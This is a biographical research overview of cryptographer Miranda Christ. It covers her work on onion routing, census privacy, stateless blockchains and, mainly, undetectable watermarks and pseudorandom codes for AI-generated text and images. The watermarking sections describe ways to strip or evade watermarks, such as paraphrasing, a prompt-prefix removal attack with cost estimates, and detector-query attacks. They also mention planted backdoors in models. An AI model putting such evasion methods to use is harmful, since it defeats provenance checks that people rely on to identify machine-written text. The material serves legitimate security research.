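# Miranda Christ, cryptographer and researcher on watermarks for AI-generated content

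## Education and early research in cryptography

Miranda Christ is a cryptographer who works on watermarks for AI-generated content. These are hidden signals added to a model's output during generation, which someone with the right key can later detect. Christ's best-known paper, written with Sam Gunn and Or Zamir in 2023, defined undetectable watermarks for language models, meaning watermarks that no efficient test can detect without the key. Christ received a PhD in computer science from Columbia University in 2026 with a thesis on watermarking. Christ's earlier papers are on other subjects, mainly anonymous messaging, census privacy and blockchains.

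Christ earned an Sc.B. in Mathematics-Computer Science from Brown University. On a home page from the doctoral years, Christ mentions working at Brown with Megumi Ando and Eli Upfal, who had together designed protocols for anonymous communication. Tal Malkin, who works on the foundations of cryptography, and Mihalis Yannakakis, who works on algorithms and computational complexity, jointly advised Christ's doctorate at Columbia. Christ describes the research that followed from this background as "practically motivated theoretical problems in cryptography".

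### Some basic ideas

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling program draws one according to those probabilities. Nearly all the probability is on a single token after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over hundreds after "Once upon a time there was a". Entropy measures that spread in bits. A certain choice has zero bits of entropy, a fair coin toss has one, and an even choice among 1,024 tokens has ten.

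The model's random draws make a watermark possible. The operator can replace true randomness with numbers computed from a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can later check whether a text matches those numbers more closely than chance would explain. If the text has no entropy, the operator has no random choices to influence and therefore can't embed a signal.

Whether anyone else can notice the steering is a question for cryptography. Cryptographers usually support the claim that a scheme is secure by proving a reduction. They assume that some well-studied problem is hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, and show how to convert any efficient attack on the scheme into an efficient solution of that problem. They seldom prove outright that nobody can break a scheme, because for most schemes such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, which is still open.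 An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. The attacker's advantage has to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the same parameter.

One of the mildest assumptions in cryptography is that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on a random input. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function. A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

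Cryptographers also need a definition of "look random", and they state it as a test. A tester queries either the keyed function or a source of truly random answers, as many times as time allows, and then guesses which of the two it was. The function is pseudorandom, or indistinguishable from the random source, if every efficient tester guesses right with a probability at most negligibly above one half. The 2023 definition of an undetectable watermark applies the same test to a watermarked model and the ordinary model.

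### Anonymity and privacy

In *Poly Onions*, Ando, Christ and colleagues (2022) sought indistinguishability in a message network, meaning that an eavesdropper should be unable to tell whether Alice is writing to Bob or to Carol. Encryption alone doesn't achieve this because it hides the contents of messages but leaves the traffic visible. In onion routing, the method behind the Tor network, Alice picks a random chain of relays and wraps the message in one layer of encryption per relay. Each relay removes a layer, which reveals the next address, and passes the rest on. When several of these wrapped messages, or onions, go through the same honest relay in the same round, an eavesdropper cannot match those going in with those coming out.

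Earlier proofs that this works assumed that every relay stays online, but in measurements of peer-to-peer networks that Ando and colleagues cite, nearly half the peers can turn over within an hour. An onion is lost if its next relay has gone offline, and the loss leaks information. If an eavesdropper sees Alice's onion disappear early and then notices that Bob received fewer onions than everybody else, Bob was probably the intended recipient.

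In 2005, Iwanik, Klonowski and Kutyłowski suggested naming a backup relay for each hop. More onions arrive that way, but a dishonest relay has two possible successors and can pick whichever is an accomplice. If a quarter of all relays are dishonest, the chance that at least one of two random candidates is dishonest is 7/16, nearly double the 1/4 chance with a single candidate.

Ando and colleagues fixed this flaw with a committee of helpers at each hop. An onion normally travels with a key header that only the first-choice relay can use. To send the onion to the second choice instead, the current relay needs a different header. The committee members check that the first choice is offline and then release shares of a secret. The current relay can rebuild that header only after it receives a preset number of shares.

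Much of the paper consists of definitions, since nobody had yet formally defined anonymity for a network like this. It defines security through a game between an attacker and a referee. The attacker chooses whom to corrupt, who goes offline and when, and the route of one onion. The referee then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee makes the onion as ordered, and if it lands tails, the referee makes two separate onions and swaps the second for the first partway along the route. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess the result of the toss with more than a negligible advantage, provided that, at the hop where the swap happens, no corrupt relay comes before the first honest, online candidate and too few helpers are corrupt to reach the threshold.

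They then proved that for a large class of protocols, anonymity in a single run of the network implies anonymity over many runs, and they built a protocol that stays anonymous under churn as long as fewer than half the parties are offline or corrupted. The protocol protects against an attacker who watches all traffic, sees everything inside the corrupted relays and decides who drops out, but not against one who makes corrupted relays discard chosen onions during a run. The model also has each party send and receive exactly one message of fixed length per run, which is far from how people use a network. Ando and colleagues list both limitations as open problems.

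The census study began as a student project in a course on anonymity and privacy that Steven Bellovin and Alex Abdo taught in spring 2021, according to *Study Confirms Differential Privacy Was the Correct Choice* (Evarts, 2022), an article for Columbia's engineering school. Christ, a doctoral student, and Sarah Radway, a senior, had read complaints that the US Census Bureau's new privacy method would distort the 2020 count. They were surprised to learn that the old method had been distorting counts for years and that hardly anyone had compared the two.

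The old method was swapping: choose some records and exchange part of their contents with records from elsewhere. The share of records exchanged is the swap rate. The Bureau gave it up after its own researchers rebuilt individual records from the published 2010 tables and found that 46% of the rebuilt records matched the originals exactly. Its replacement was differential privacy, which adds random noise under a formal guarantee. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and y that differ in one person's row, and any set S of possible outputs,

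Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

This, too, is about telling apart two cases, here the data with and without one person in it. The number ε limits how far apart the two cases may be, and the bound holds against every observer, however much computing power they have.

Critics such as the National Congress of American Indians feared that noise would hurt small populations most. In *Differential Privacy and Swapping*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2022, Christ, Radway and Bellovin first analysed mathematically how swapping affects such groups. If a group makes up a fraction α of a neighbourhood and β of the whole dataset, random swapping at rate κ shifts its share of the neighbourhood by κ|β − α| on average. For example, in a state that is 10% Asian, a 20% swap rate lowers the published Asian share of a 60% Asian neighbourhood to about 50%. The paper gives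 this formula as the expected absolute error, but it is strictly a lower bound on that error, since chance changes the numbers even when α equals β. The bound still grows with the difference between α and β. A second theorem shows that the probability of finding a given number of unique records falls exponentially as a population grows. Because the Bureau swapped unusual records more often, swapping distorted the data for small communities more.

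They then built synthetic census records to measure it, because real ones stay sealed for 72 years. The records covered nine counties of varying diversity, in neighbourhoods of 600 to 1,500 people, and listed each person's age, sex, Hispanic origin, race, household size and household tenure. They ran several kinds of swapping on these records, at rates from 1% to 100%, and a simple differentially private mechanism that counts the people in each combination of attributes and adds noise to every count. They could not afford to test the Bureau's own algorithm, because the 5,000 runs they needed would have cost nearly $16 million, at $3,175 a run.

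To test the privacy of swapped data, Christ and her co-authors simulated an attacker who has a public list of everyone's age, race and household size and wants to learn who is Hispanic. In the neighbourhood from Alameda County, California, swap rates below 20% left more than 0.5% of people identifiable, which they judged unacceptable. At rates above 20%, swapping's error exceeded 0.07 on a measure that gives extra weight to small groups. Differential privacy's error generally stayed below 0.07 for ε from 2 to 10, the range they considered reasonable. The attacker was nearly five times as likely to identify a minority resident as a resident in general. In a largely homogeneous neighbourhood in Washington County, 38 of 1,090 residents belonged to minorities, and with wide age bands the attacker could still identify about a tenth of them after 80% of the records had been swapped.

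The accuracy results seem solid for data of this shape, but the privacy comparison is weaker. The attack needs individual rows, and the differentially private method outputs a table of counts, so Christ and colleagues judged swapping by the attack and differential privacy by its mathematical guarantee. They state that they did not work out which swap rates and values of ε give equal privacy. The guarantee is also weak at the high end of their range of ε. At ε = 10, the two probabilities it compares may differ by a factor of about 22,000. Radway told Evarts that the study showed the Bureau had made the right decision, but testing a simplified mechanism on synthetic data can't establish that. The narrower finding, that swapping was no safer for minorities, still stands. Both methods have more difficulty with more detailed surveys. With 15 attributes per person, no version of swapping brought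 identification below 15%, even at a swap rate of 100%, and the simple noise mechanism lost much of its accuracy.

In *Counting Kindergartners* (2022), Radway and Christ applied the comparison to school planning, where districts rely on counts of children of a single age to predict enrolment. They revisited the comparison in *The Impact of De-Identification on Single-Year-of-Age Counts* (2023), using school districts of different sizes and age distributions.

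### Blockchains and lower bounds

In the summer and autumn of 2022, Christ interned at a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, working with Joseph Bonneau on a question about blockchain storage. The computers that check transactions on a blockchain, called validators, must track which coins are unspent to prevent people from spending the same coin twice. At the time, this meant storing a list of about 80 million entries for Bitcoin, and some 200 million accounts taking up 35 gigabytes for Ethereum. Designers had therefore proposed "stateless" blockchains, in which validators keep only a short fingerprint of all the balances and each user keeps a witness, a small proof that their balance is included in the fingerprint.

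Witnesses in these designs become outdated. Christ and Bonneau use a Merkle tree to explain why in *On the impossibility of stateless blockchains*, a post for general readers. Each leaf of the tree is a balance, each node above is a hash (a short digest) of the two nodes below it, and validators store only the root. A user's witness lists the neighbouring nodes along the path from leaf to root. When someone else spends a coin, a leaf changes, one of those neighbours changes with it, and the old witness fails. Users would have to follow everyone else's transactions to spend their own money, which defeats the purpose of keeping keys on an offline device.

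All known designs had this flaw. In *Limits on Revocable Proof Systems, With Implications for Stateless Blockchains*, a paper from the Financial Cryptography 2023 conference, Christ and Bonneau (2024) proved that future designs will have it too. To cover designs not yet invented, they defined a revocable proof system, an abstract description of what every design must do. It has four procedures, which set up public parameters, turn a set of valid statements into a short state and a proof for each statement, revoke some of the statements and update the rest, and check a proof against the state. Valid statements must have proofs that pass, and no efficient attacker should be able to find a passing proof for a revoked statement. For a blockchain, the statements are unspent coins or current balances, and spending revokes them.

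The impossibility argument supposes that witnesses never need updating, and that Alice and Bob both know the balances of n accounts and all the witnesses. Alice chooses any subset of the accounts, spends a coin from each, and sends Bob only the new state. Bob checks every old witness against it. The witnesses for the accounts Alice chose must fail, since otherwise she could spend the same money twice, and the rest pass by assumption. Bob therefore learns which of the 2^n possible subsets Alice chose, and by Claude Shannon's coding theorem, communicating that takes at least n bits. So the state must be about n bits long, one for each account, which contradicts the requirement that it be short.

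In the full theorem up to k bystanders may lose their witnesses. Alice adds a list of those bystanders to the message, at lg n bits each (lg is the logarithm to base 2), and Bob strikes them out before reading off the answer. If X is the collection of subsets that Alice can revoke while breaking at most k other witnesses, the size of the state in bits satisfies

|V| ≥ lg |X| − ⌈k lg n⌉.

When m coins change hands, either the state is nearly as large as a full list of the changes, or on the order of m / lg n users who weren't involved need new witnesses. With 2^33 accounts, roughly one for every person alive, and 24,000 transactions a second, Visa's maximum, the bound comes to about 125 million witness changes a day. Enlarging the state makes little difference to this number until the state is very large.

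The decoding step in this proof requires all the revoked proofs in a given set to fail, but an ordinary security definition guarantees only that most revocations take effect. Christ and Bonneau therefore define X so that it counts only sets in which all the revoked proofs fail. They point out a small gap at this step in an earlier lower bound by Camacho and Hevia.

The argument relies on counting bits, so faster computers will not overcome the limit. Chains can still be stateless in a weaker sense if users constantly refresh their witnesses or leave the job to outside parties called proof-serving nodes, which Christ and Bonneau consider the most promising option. They also note that updating witnesses in bulk is more efficient, so a few big operators would probably end up serving almost everyone, and an attack on those few could stop many people from spending their coins. Christ has since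 written a preprint with Bonneau and others on how often witnesses must change in cryptographic accumulators, one of the tools used in stateless designs.

With Yannakakis, Christ wrote *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which appeared at the theory conference STOC in 2023. Policy iteration is a classical algorithm for planning a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. It runs very slowly on some inputs, and smoothed complexity is a way to test whether small changes to those inputs would remove the problem. It measures the average running time after small random changes to the worst possible input.

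In the summer of 2023, Christ interned in the cryptography group at Mysten Labs, a blockchain company, which led to work on zero-knowledge range proofs. These proofs convince a checker that a secret number lies in a given interval and reveal nothing else about it. *Zero-Knowledge Range Proofs* (2023), a Mysten Labs post that Christ co-wrote, gives the example of a sealed-bid auction in which Alice must show that her bid does not exceed her account balance without revealing the bid. Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues compared the many existing constructions and their trade-offs in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey).

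Christ's longest-running line of work outside watermarking concerns shared randomness. Many blockchain protocols need random numbers that no participant can manipulate, for example to choose who adds the next block. Christ lists two 2024 papers on this with Choi, Bonneau and others, one on beacons that publish such numbers at large scale and one on electing leaders secretly but accountably. She also lists a preprint on how much public randomness modern consensus protocols need. At EUROCRYPT 2025, Bonneau, Bünz, Christ and Efron showed that a fair joint coin toss requires delay functions if most of the participants may be dishonest. Delay functions are computations that take a minimum amount of time no matter how many processors are used. Without a delay, a dishonest participant can work out the result early and quit before the others learn it.

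## Undetectable watermarks with Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, 2023

### Two earlier methods

By early 2023, two methods of watermarking language models were public. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, devised one of them while on leave at OpenAI. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he dates the proposal to shortly after his leave began, before ChatGPT came out. He spoke about the project in a November 2022 lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, and explained it further in a podcast interview with Filan (2023).

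In this scheme, a pseudorandom function takes the last few tokens and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1 for each candidate next token i. If the model gives candidate i probability p_i, the sampler picks the candidate with the largest r_i^(1/p_i). This rule selects each candidate with probability exactly p_i, so a single choice looks like an ordinary random draw. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that they are suspiciously high for the chosen tokens.

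The problem is that the function returns the same numbers whenever the same few tokens recur. If a user asks for the same story a hundred times, the watermarked model continues "Once upon a time there was a" the same way every time, while the ordinary model continues it in many different ways.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published the other method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* in January 2023. At each step, a keyed hash of the preceding token splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The sampler multiplies the weight of every green token by a constant, e^δ. With δ = 2, an even choice between a green and a red token becomes roughly 88 to 12. The detector counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unwatermarked text contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a text with 140 is almost certainly watermarked.

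This method measurably changes the model's word choices. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a larger language model to rate how improbable the watermarked text was, and they acknowledge that a stronger watermark may distort the text. Outsiders can also look for the change without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, describes a test by Gloaguen and colleagues that gives the model the same choice after many different contexts and checks whether some contexts consistently make a word less likely. The choice must be uncertain, because a watermark barely affects a near-certain one.

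### What the three authors set out to prove

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir asked whether a watermark could avoid making any detectable change. Christ was then at Columbia, Gunn at UC Berkeley and Zamir at Princeton. They list themselves alphabetically, as equal contributors. Zamir had worked on a related question the year before, in a paper with Shafi Goldwasser and others on planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models.

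In slides for a talk on the paper, Christ, Gunn and Zamir illustrate the problem with word lists by supposing that "banana" is on the red list, which makes the model less likely to talk about bananas. The example fits a simplified variant that always uses the same list. In the original scheme, as *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes, the lists change with the preceding tokens. No word is therefore disfavored everywhere, but after any given context, the words on the red list are still less likely to be chosen.

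Christ and her co-authors define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. Setup draws a secret key sk, Wat generates watermarked text in response to a prompt, and Detect takes a text and returns true or false. Detect has no access to the prompt or the model. This is realistic, according to notes from an MIT course (2026), because people who need to identify AI-generated text usually have only the text.

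**Undetectability** applies the test for pseudorandom functions to models: no efficient tester without the key can tell the watermarked model from the ordinary one. The tester D may choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. D may also look up the ordinary model's exact probabilities. If Plain stands for the ordinary model's responses, the requirement is

|Pr[D(Model, Plain) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Wat) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ),

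where λ is the security parameter and negl(λ) is a negligible quantity. Aaronson's scheme does not meet this requirement, because the tester can make the model repeat itself.

Undetectability also means that the watermark doesn't noticeably lower the quality of the text. If an automatic test gave watermarked essays noticeably lower marks than ordinary ones, anyone could detect the watermark by running the test on a large batch of responses. If the operator published the key, everyone could detect the watermark, but the text would still be no worse by any measure that doesn't involve the key.

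**Soundness** means that text written without the key is almost never flagged. For every text x,

Pr[Detect(x) = true] ≤ negl(λ),

where the probability is over the random choice of key. The text is fixed, so the guarantee applies to every author and every style. Detectors that judge by style can't offer this, and Christ and colleagues cite news reports of students falsely accused on the strength of such tools, and a study in which non-native English writers were flagged more often. Soundness does not protect someone whose document has had a watermarked passage pasted into it, since that passage depends on the key. The slides list provably unforgeable watermarks as a direction for future work.

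**Completeness** means that the detector catches watermarked output with enough entropy in it. If x is a watermarked response of length L and b(L) is the entropy required at that length, then

Pr[Detect(x) = false and H(x) ≥ b(L)] ≤ negl(λ).

Here H(x) is what Christ, Gunn and Zamir call the empirical entropy of a particular response x. It equals −log₂ of the probability that the ordinary model would give exactly that response.

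The definition uses the entropy of individual responses because average entropy can be misleading. For example, a model that returns an empty answer 99% of the time and otherwise prints 100,000 random bits has an average entropy above 1,000 bits, but a sound and undetectable scheme can watermark only about 1% of its responses. Flagging the empty answer would make the scheme unsound, and changing how often the model gives that answer would make the watermark detectable.

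A response with no entropy can't carry a watermark, and Christ and colleagues prove that an undetectable one can't work with very little entropy either. At most 2^t responses to a prompt have t bits of entropy or less, so a tester can submit the prompt repeatedly and compare how often each of these responses appears with its probability without a watermark. If the scheme watermarks a noticeable share of them, the tester will detect this in time roughly exponential in t. Christ and colleagues also prove that undetectability requires a limit on the tester's computing time, because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible key and check whether any of them flags too many responses.

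### How the watermark works

The construction first turns tokens into bits. GPT-4's vocabulary had 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to give each one its own code. The probability that the first bit is 1 is the total probability of all tokens whose codes start with 1. After choosing that bit, the sampler calculates the probabilities for the second from the tokens that remain, and so on. The probability of any given text is unchanged, but each choice now has only two options, 0 or 1.

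Suppose that the model gives the next bit, x_j, a probability p_j of being 1. The sampler takes a number u_j between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if u_j ≤ p_j, and outputs 0 otherwise. If u_j is uniformly random, the bit is 1 with probability exactly p_j. To anyone who knows u_j, however, the bit carries a trace, because ones tend to go with low numbers and zeros with high numbers. The detector measures this with a score for each bit:

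s_j = ln(1/u_j) if x_j = 1, and s_j = ln(1/(1 − u_j)) if x_j = 0.

The average score per bit is 1 for text unrelated to the numbers and 1 + ln 2 · H(p_j) for watermarked text, where H(p_j) is the entropy of that bit. A bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 therefore adds about 0.69 to the average, and a bit whose value is certain adds nothing. The detector can compute the score without knowing p_j.

The operator could store one long list of random numbers and reuse it for every response. According to the slides, a scheme that Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed in 2023 shares random numbers between generator and detector in this way, and it is undetectable for a single response of limited length. Across many responses, the first bit always depends on the same u_1 and the second on the same u_2, so a tester can notice the repetition. A pseudorandom function could replace the stored list with a short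 key, but the repetition would remain.

Each response therefore needs its own label r, so that the function can compute u_j from r and j. The detector has to recover the label from the text alone. If the labels came from a counter, the detector would have to try every value used so far. Writing the label openly into the text would reveal the watermark.

Christ and colleagues use the opening of the response as the label. The sampler starts with true randomness and adds up the entropy of its choices. When the total reaches λ bits, the text so far becomes the seed r. From then on, the sampler sets u_j = F(r, j), where F is the pseudorandom function with the secret key. In an example from the slides, the model writes an essay on music and mathematics, and a passage with 40 bits of entropy is the seed.

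The detector doesn't know where the seed ends, so it tries every possible opening stretch of the text as the seed. For each one, it computes the numbers that seed would have produced and adds up the scores of the n bits that follow. It flags the text if any total exceeds n + λ√n. A wrong seed produces numbers unrelated to the text, so its total is typical of text without a watermark.

The proof of undetectability first replaces F with a truly random function. The watermarked output then differs from ordinary output only if a seed repeats, and after t − 1 responses the chance that the next one repeats a seed is at most (t − 1)/2^λ. Any efficient tester who could notice the watermark when the scheme uses F could therefore tell F from a random function. The scheme's security thus depends only on the existence of one-way functions. Undetectability and soundness hold for any model and any text.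 Earlier steganography methods, which hide messages in ordinary-looking content, generally needed assumptions about entropy, because the encoder could only draw samples and couldn't tell how much entropy had built up. A language model supplies the probabilities, so the sampler can track the entropy as it generates text.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir presented the work at the Real World Crypto symposium (RWC) in 2024, and *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* appeared in that year's proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT).

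### A worked example and the entropy requirement

Suppose 400 bits follow the seed, each as unpredictable as a fair coin. Without the watermark, each bit's score has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the total averages 400 with a standard deviation of 20. With the watermark, the total averages 400 × (1 + ln 2), or about 677, with the same standard deviation, so the two averages are almost 14 standard deviations apart. Gao and Wang (2026) derive the same two formulas for the expected score in *Watermarking (Part 2)*, notes from the next lecture of the MIT course.

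With λ = 10, for example, the threshold is 600. The paper's general bound on the probability of a false positive for one seed is (4/5)^λ, about 11% here, but the sharper inequality behind it gives about 4 in 10^17. A watermarked text scores below 600 at most about once in 1,700 cases.

For a complete response of L bits, the paper guarantees detection if

H(x) ≥ (4/ln 2) · λ · √L.

The square root arises because chance variation in the score grows with √L, while the watermark's contribution grows with the entropy. A text four times as long needs twice as much total entropy, or half as much per bit. The entropy of ordinary prose grows roughly in proportion to its length, so the watermark can be detected in a long enough essay. Predictable passages, such as standard blocks of computer code, make detection harder because they add chance variation but almost no signal.

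This guarantee requires very long texts at common security levels. In the proofs, λ sets both the entropy of the seed and the detection threshold. Ten bits of entropy would be far too few, since seeds would soon repeat. At λ = 128, a common security level, the threshold for 400 bits would be 2,960, far too high to reach, and the formula would require about 546,000 fair-coin bits. An operator could set the two separately, combining a long seed with a lower threshold, but the theorem does not establish how short a text would then be detectable in practice.

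The paper also contains a simpler scheme whose entropy requirement, 6λ bits, does not grow with the length of the response. The model generates whole responses until the pseudorandom function turns one into b zero bits. With b = 10, this takes an average of about 1,025 attempts per response, and the detector flags about one unwatermarked text in 1,024. Christ and colleagues left open whether an efficient and fully sound scheme could have such a low entropy requirement.

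### Editing and removal

The construction's main weakness is that modest editing can destroy the signal. If someone changes a single word in the seed, the pseudorandom function returns unrelated numbers, and the score of everything after it drops to the ordinary average. Watermarks based on word lists withstand editing better. When each list depends only on the preceding token, changing a word affects only the colour of that word and the next.

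Christ and colleagues reduced the problem with a second version that works in blocks. The sampler writes the first block normally and uses it as the seed for the second. Once the second block has enough entropy, it seeds the third, and so on. The detector tries every stretch of the text as a possible seed, which takes many more attempts. It can recognise any unbroken excerpt with at least (8/ln 2) · λ · √L bits of entropy, where L is now the length of the excerpt. A user can no longer remove the watermark by rewriting the opening or copying one long section. But the detector needs two neighbouring blocks to be unchanged, so light edits throughout the text can still prevent detection.

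Christ, Gunn and Zamir acknowledge that paraphrasing, translating or replacing words may remove their watermark, as well as those of Aaronson and of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. They also prove that if users can dictate how a response begins, anyone willing to make as many requests as the text has tokens can obtain unwatermarked text from any model with an undetectable watermark. A better design cannot prevent this, because the proof relies only on the watermark being undetectable.

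They thought this attack was probably impractical for texts of reasonable length. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, they estimated that it would raise the cost of an 8,000-token response from $0.48 to $960.36. The attack is more practical for short texts because its cost grows roughly with the square of the length. By the same formula, an 800-token response would have cost less than $10.

Christ and colleagues concluded that the useful question was which kinds of removal an undetectable watermark could withstand. They asked in particular whether a watermark could be detected when the surviving parts of a text were not consecutive. Christ and Gunn later worked on this problem using pseudorandom codes.

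## Pseudorandom codes and watermarks that survive editing, 2024 to 2026

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, CRYPTO 2024) replaced the 2023 scheme's pseudorandom function with an error-correcting code whose codewords look random, to make the watermark survive editing.

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. The simplest code repeats every bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority value. More efficient codes use parity checks, which require certain groups of bits to contain an even number of 1s. If a check covers bits 2, 5 and 9, and a received string has an odd number of 1s in those positions, at least one of those bits has changed. Codewords are the strings that satisfy all the checks.

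Only the keyholder can detect the redundancy in a pseudorandom code. To everyone else, the codewords look like fresh random bits, no matter how many they collect. Ordinary codewords would make a poor hidden signal because anyone can see their redundancy.

### From codeword to text

As in the 2023 scheme, the model's output is a string of bits. Christ and Gunn's sampler takes a seed with one bit x_i for each output bit. If the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, with p at most ½, the sampler outputs 1 with probability 2p when x_i is 1 and always outputs 0 when x_i is 0. When x_i is a fair coin toss, the overall probability of a 1 is p, the same as the model's. For p above ½, the roles of 0 and 1 swap.

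Under this rule, the output bit equals x_i with probability ½ + p. The bits always match at p = ½, match 60% of the time at p = 0.1, and match only by chance when the model is certain. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the seed, which the detector can read without the prompt or the model.

The operator draws a new codeword for each response to avoid the repetition that a stored seed would cause, and the detector checks whether the text resembles a codeword with errors. The code has to tolerate the combined errors from users' edits and from words that were too predictable for the codeword to influence much.

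Christ and Gunn observe that the earlier hash-based watermarks contain a weak code of this kind, in which each bit is a keyed function of the ℓ bits before it. One changed bit spoils every check that involves it, so the error rate has to stay well below 1/ℓ. A smaller ℓ tolerates more errors but worsens the repetition problem of Aaronson's scheme.

### Sparse checks as a secret key

Their own code relies on learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of finding a secret string s of g bits from a long list of equations, each giving the parity (even or odd) of the sum of a random subset of those bits. Standard elimination finds s quickly if every equation is correct, but nobody knows an efficient method if a tenth of them are wrong. Let G be a random table of bits with n rows and g columns, e a string of n bits that are mostly zero, and ⊕ addition without carrying. The LPN assumption is that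 Gs ⊕ e looks like n random bits even to someone who knows G.

Noisy codewords of the form Gs ⊕ e look random, which hides a signal from outsiders but also from the operator. To let the operator detect it, Christ and Gunn have the operator first pick a secret list P of r parity checks, each covering only t of the n positions, and then pick G at random from the tables whose codewords satisfy every check (PG = 0). To make a codeword, the encoder draws a new s and a new e and outputs Gs ⊕ e ⊕ z, where z is a fixed random string. Without z, a string of all zeros would pass every check under every key, so the scheme would not be sound.

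The detector removes z and flags the text if fewer than (½ − n^(−1/4)) · r of the checks fail. The operator can publish G and z so that anyone can add the watermark, but only the holder of P can detect it.

Suppose each check covers 3 bits and 10% of the bits have flipped at random. A check still holds if none of its bits has flipped, which has probability 0.9³ = 72.9%, or if exactly two have, which adds 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%. About 75.6% of the checks therefore hold, compared with 50% for unrelated text. Out of 1,000 checks, about 756 would hold, compared with about 500 for unrelated text, where the count has a standard deviation of only about 16.

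Real codes need longer checks, because an attacker can find 3-bit checks by trial. A codeword of 16,384 bits has about 730 billion possible groups of three, few enough for a computer to test each against a collection of codewords. Longer checks are harder to guess but give the detector less signal. A check on t bits holds with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2p)^t) when a fraction p of the bits has flipped. With 30-bit checks and the same 10% of errors, the probability is 50.06%, and the detector would need about 650,000 checks for the difference from 50% to equal one standard deviation. Christ and Gunn let t grow in proportion to log n, where n is the codeword length, which is about as fast as it can grow while the code still tolerates a constant rate of errors.

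### Assumptions and edits

For the watermark to be undetectable, LPN must be hard and G must not reveal P. Christ and Gunn prove security under either of two assumptions:

- LPN is hard even for attackers who run for 2^O(√n) steps, where n is the size of the LPN problem. In this version G has so few columns that it is statistically random and reveals nothing about P. The secret s is then very short, which is why LPN has to resist stronger attackers.
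- LPN and a problem called planted XOR are both hard for polynomial-time attackers. Planted XOR asks for a way to tell a random linear space from one in which somebody has hidden a sparse parity check.

Christ and Gunn acknowledge that planted XOR is not a standard assumption. In *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024), Surendra Ghentiyala and Venkatesan Guruswami describe Christ and Gunn's assumptions as relatively strong. They built public-key codes from other assumptions, including one about hidden structures in random hypergraphs.

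The code withstands substitutions at any constant rate below one half. Deletions are harder to handle, because removing one bit shifts all the later ones. Christ and Gunn encode each bit of the codeword as the majority value of a block of random bits. Random deletions move the block boundaries a little, but most blocks keep the same majority, and those that don't become substitutions in the codeword.

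The resulting watermark survives cropping, random substitutions at any constant rate below ½, and random deletions at any constant rate below 1, as long as enough high-entropy text remains. This answers the 2023 question of whether a watermark can be detected when the remaining text is not consecutive. The deletion result also assumes that the text has few repeated words, and it doesn't cover deletions chosen by an attacker. The same codes also led to the first steganography scheme that tolerates errors without requiring the sender and receiver to keep track of past messages, which settled an old question in that field.

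### Attackers who can query the detector

These proofs assume that whoever edits the text has learned nothing from other watermarked responses or from the detector. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach showed why this assumption matters with a contrived model that watermarks its answers unless the prompt contains the watermark. A user can exploit this by pasting a watermarked answer back in and receiving an unmarked one, but an editor who sees only one response can't.

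In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024, published at STOC 2025), Alrabiah, Ananth, Christ, Yevgeniy Dodis and Gunn proved that a slightly modified version of the 2024 code withstands an attacker who knows G and chooses the errors accordingly. A superpolynomial number of sparse checks are consistent with any given G, and to the attacker, the operator's checks are a random sample of them. To fool the detector, the attacker would need to break about half of all those checks, which an error pattern that changes few bits can't do.

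The code tolerates any error rate below ½ when the detector only has to determine whether a watermark is present. If the codeword carries a one-bit message, the limit falls to ¼, and no design can raise it. Two random-looking codewords, one for 0 and one for 1, agree in about half their positions. An attacker can therefore construct a string that differs from each in only about a quarter of the positions, so the decoder can't reliably tell which message was encoded.

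A code can also be too robust when attackers have access to the detector. If the detector sometimes accepts strings farther from a codeword than its stated limit, the pattern of acceptances may leak information about the key. Alrabiah and colleagues include in each codeword the seed that generated it and an authentication tag. The decoder can then rebuild the original codeword, measure exactly how far the submitted string is from it, and reject anything over the limit. They prove that an attacker can't distinguish this system from an ideal one that outputs truly random strings, stores them, and accepts any string close enough to one of them.

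When the encoding key is public, their proof treats a hash function as perfectly random, an idealisation called the random oracle model. *Chosen Ciphertext Secure Pseudorandom Codes in the Standard Model* (Döttling, Joux and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for this idealisation. *Advancing Pseudorandom Codes* (Chen, Mao and Yi, 2026) independently did so for a weaker attacker, who must stop querying the detector before receiving the codeword under attack.

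### Images, text and practical parameters

Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song applied the 2024 code to images. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from a grid of random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their method sets the signs of these numbers according to a codeword. The detector runs the model backwards to estimate the starting numbers, then decodes their signs.

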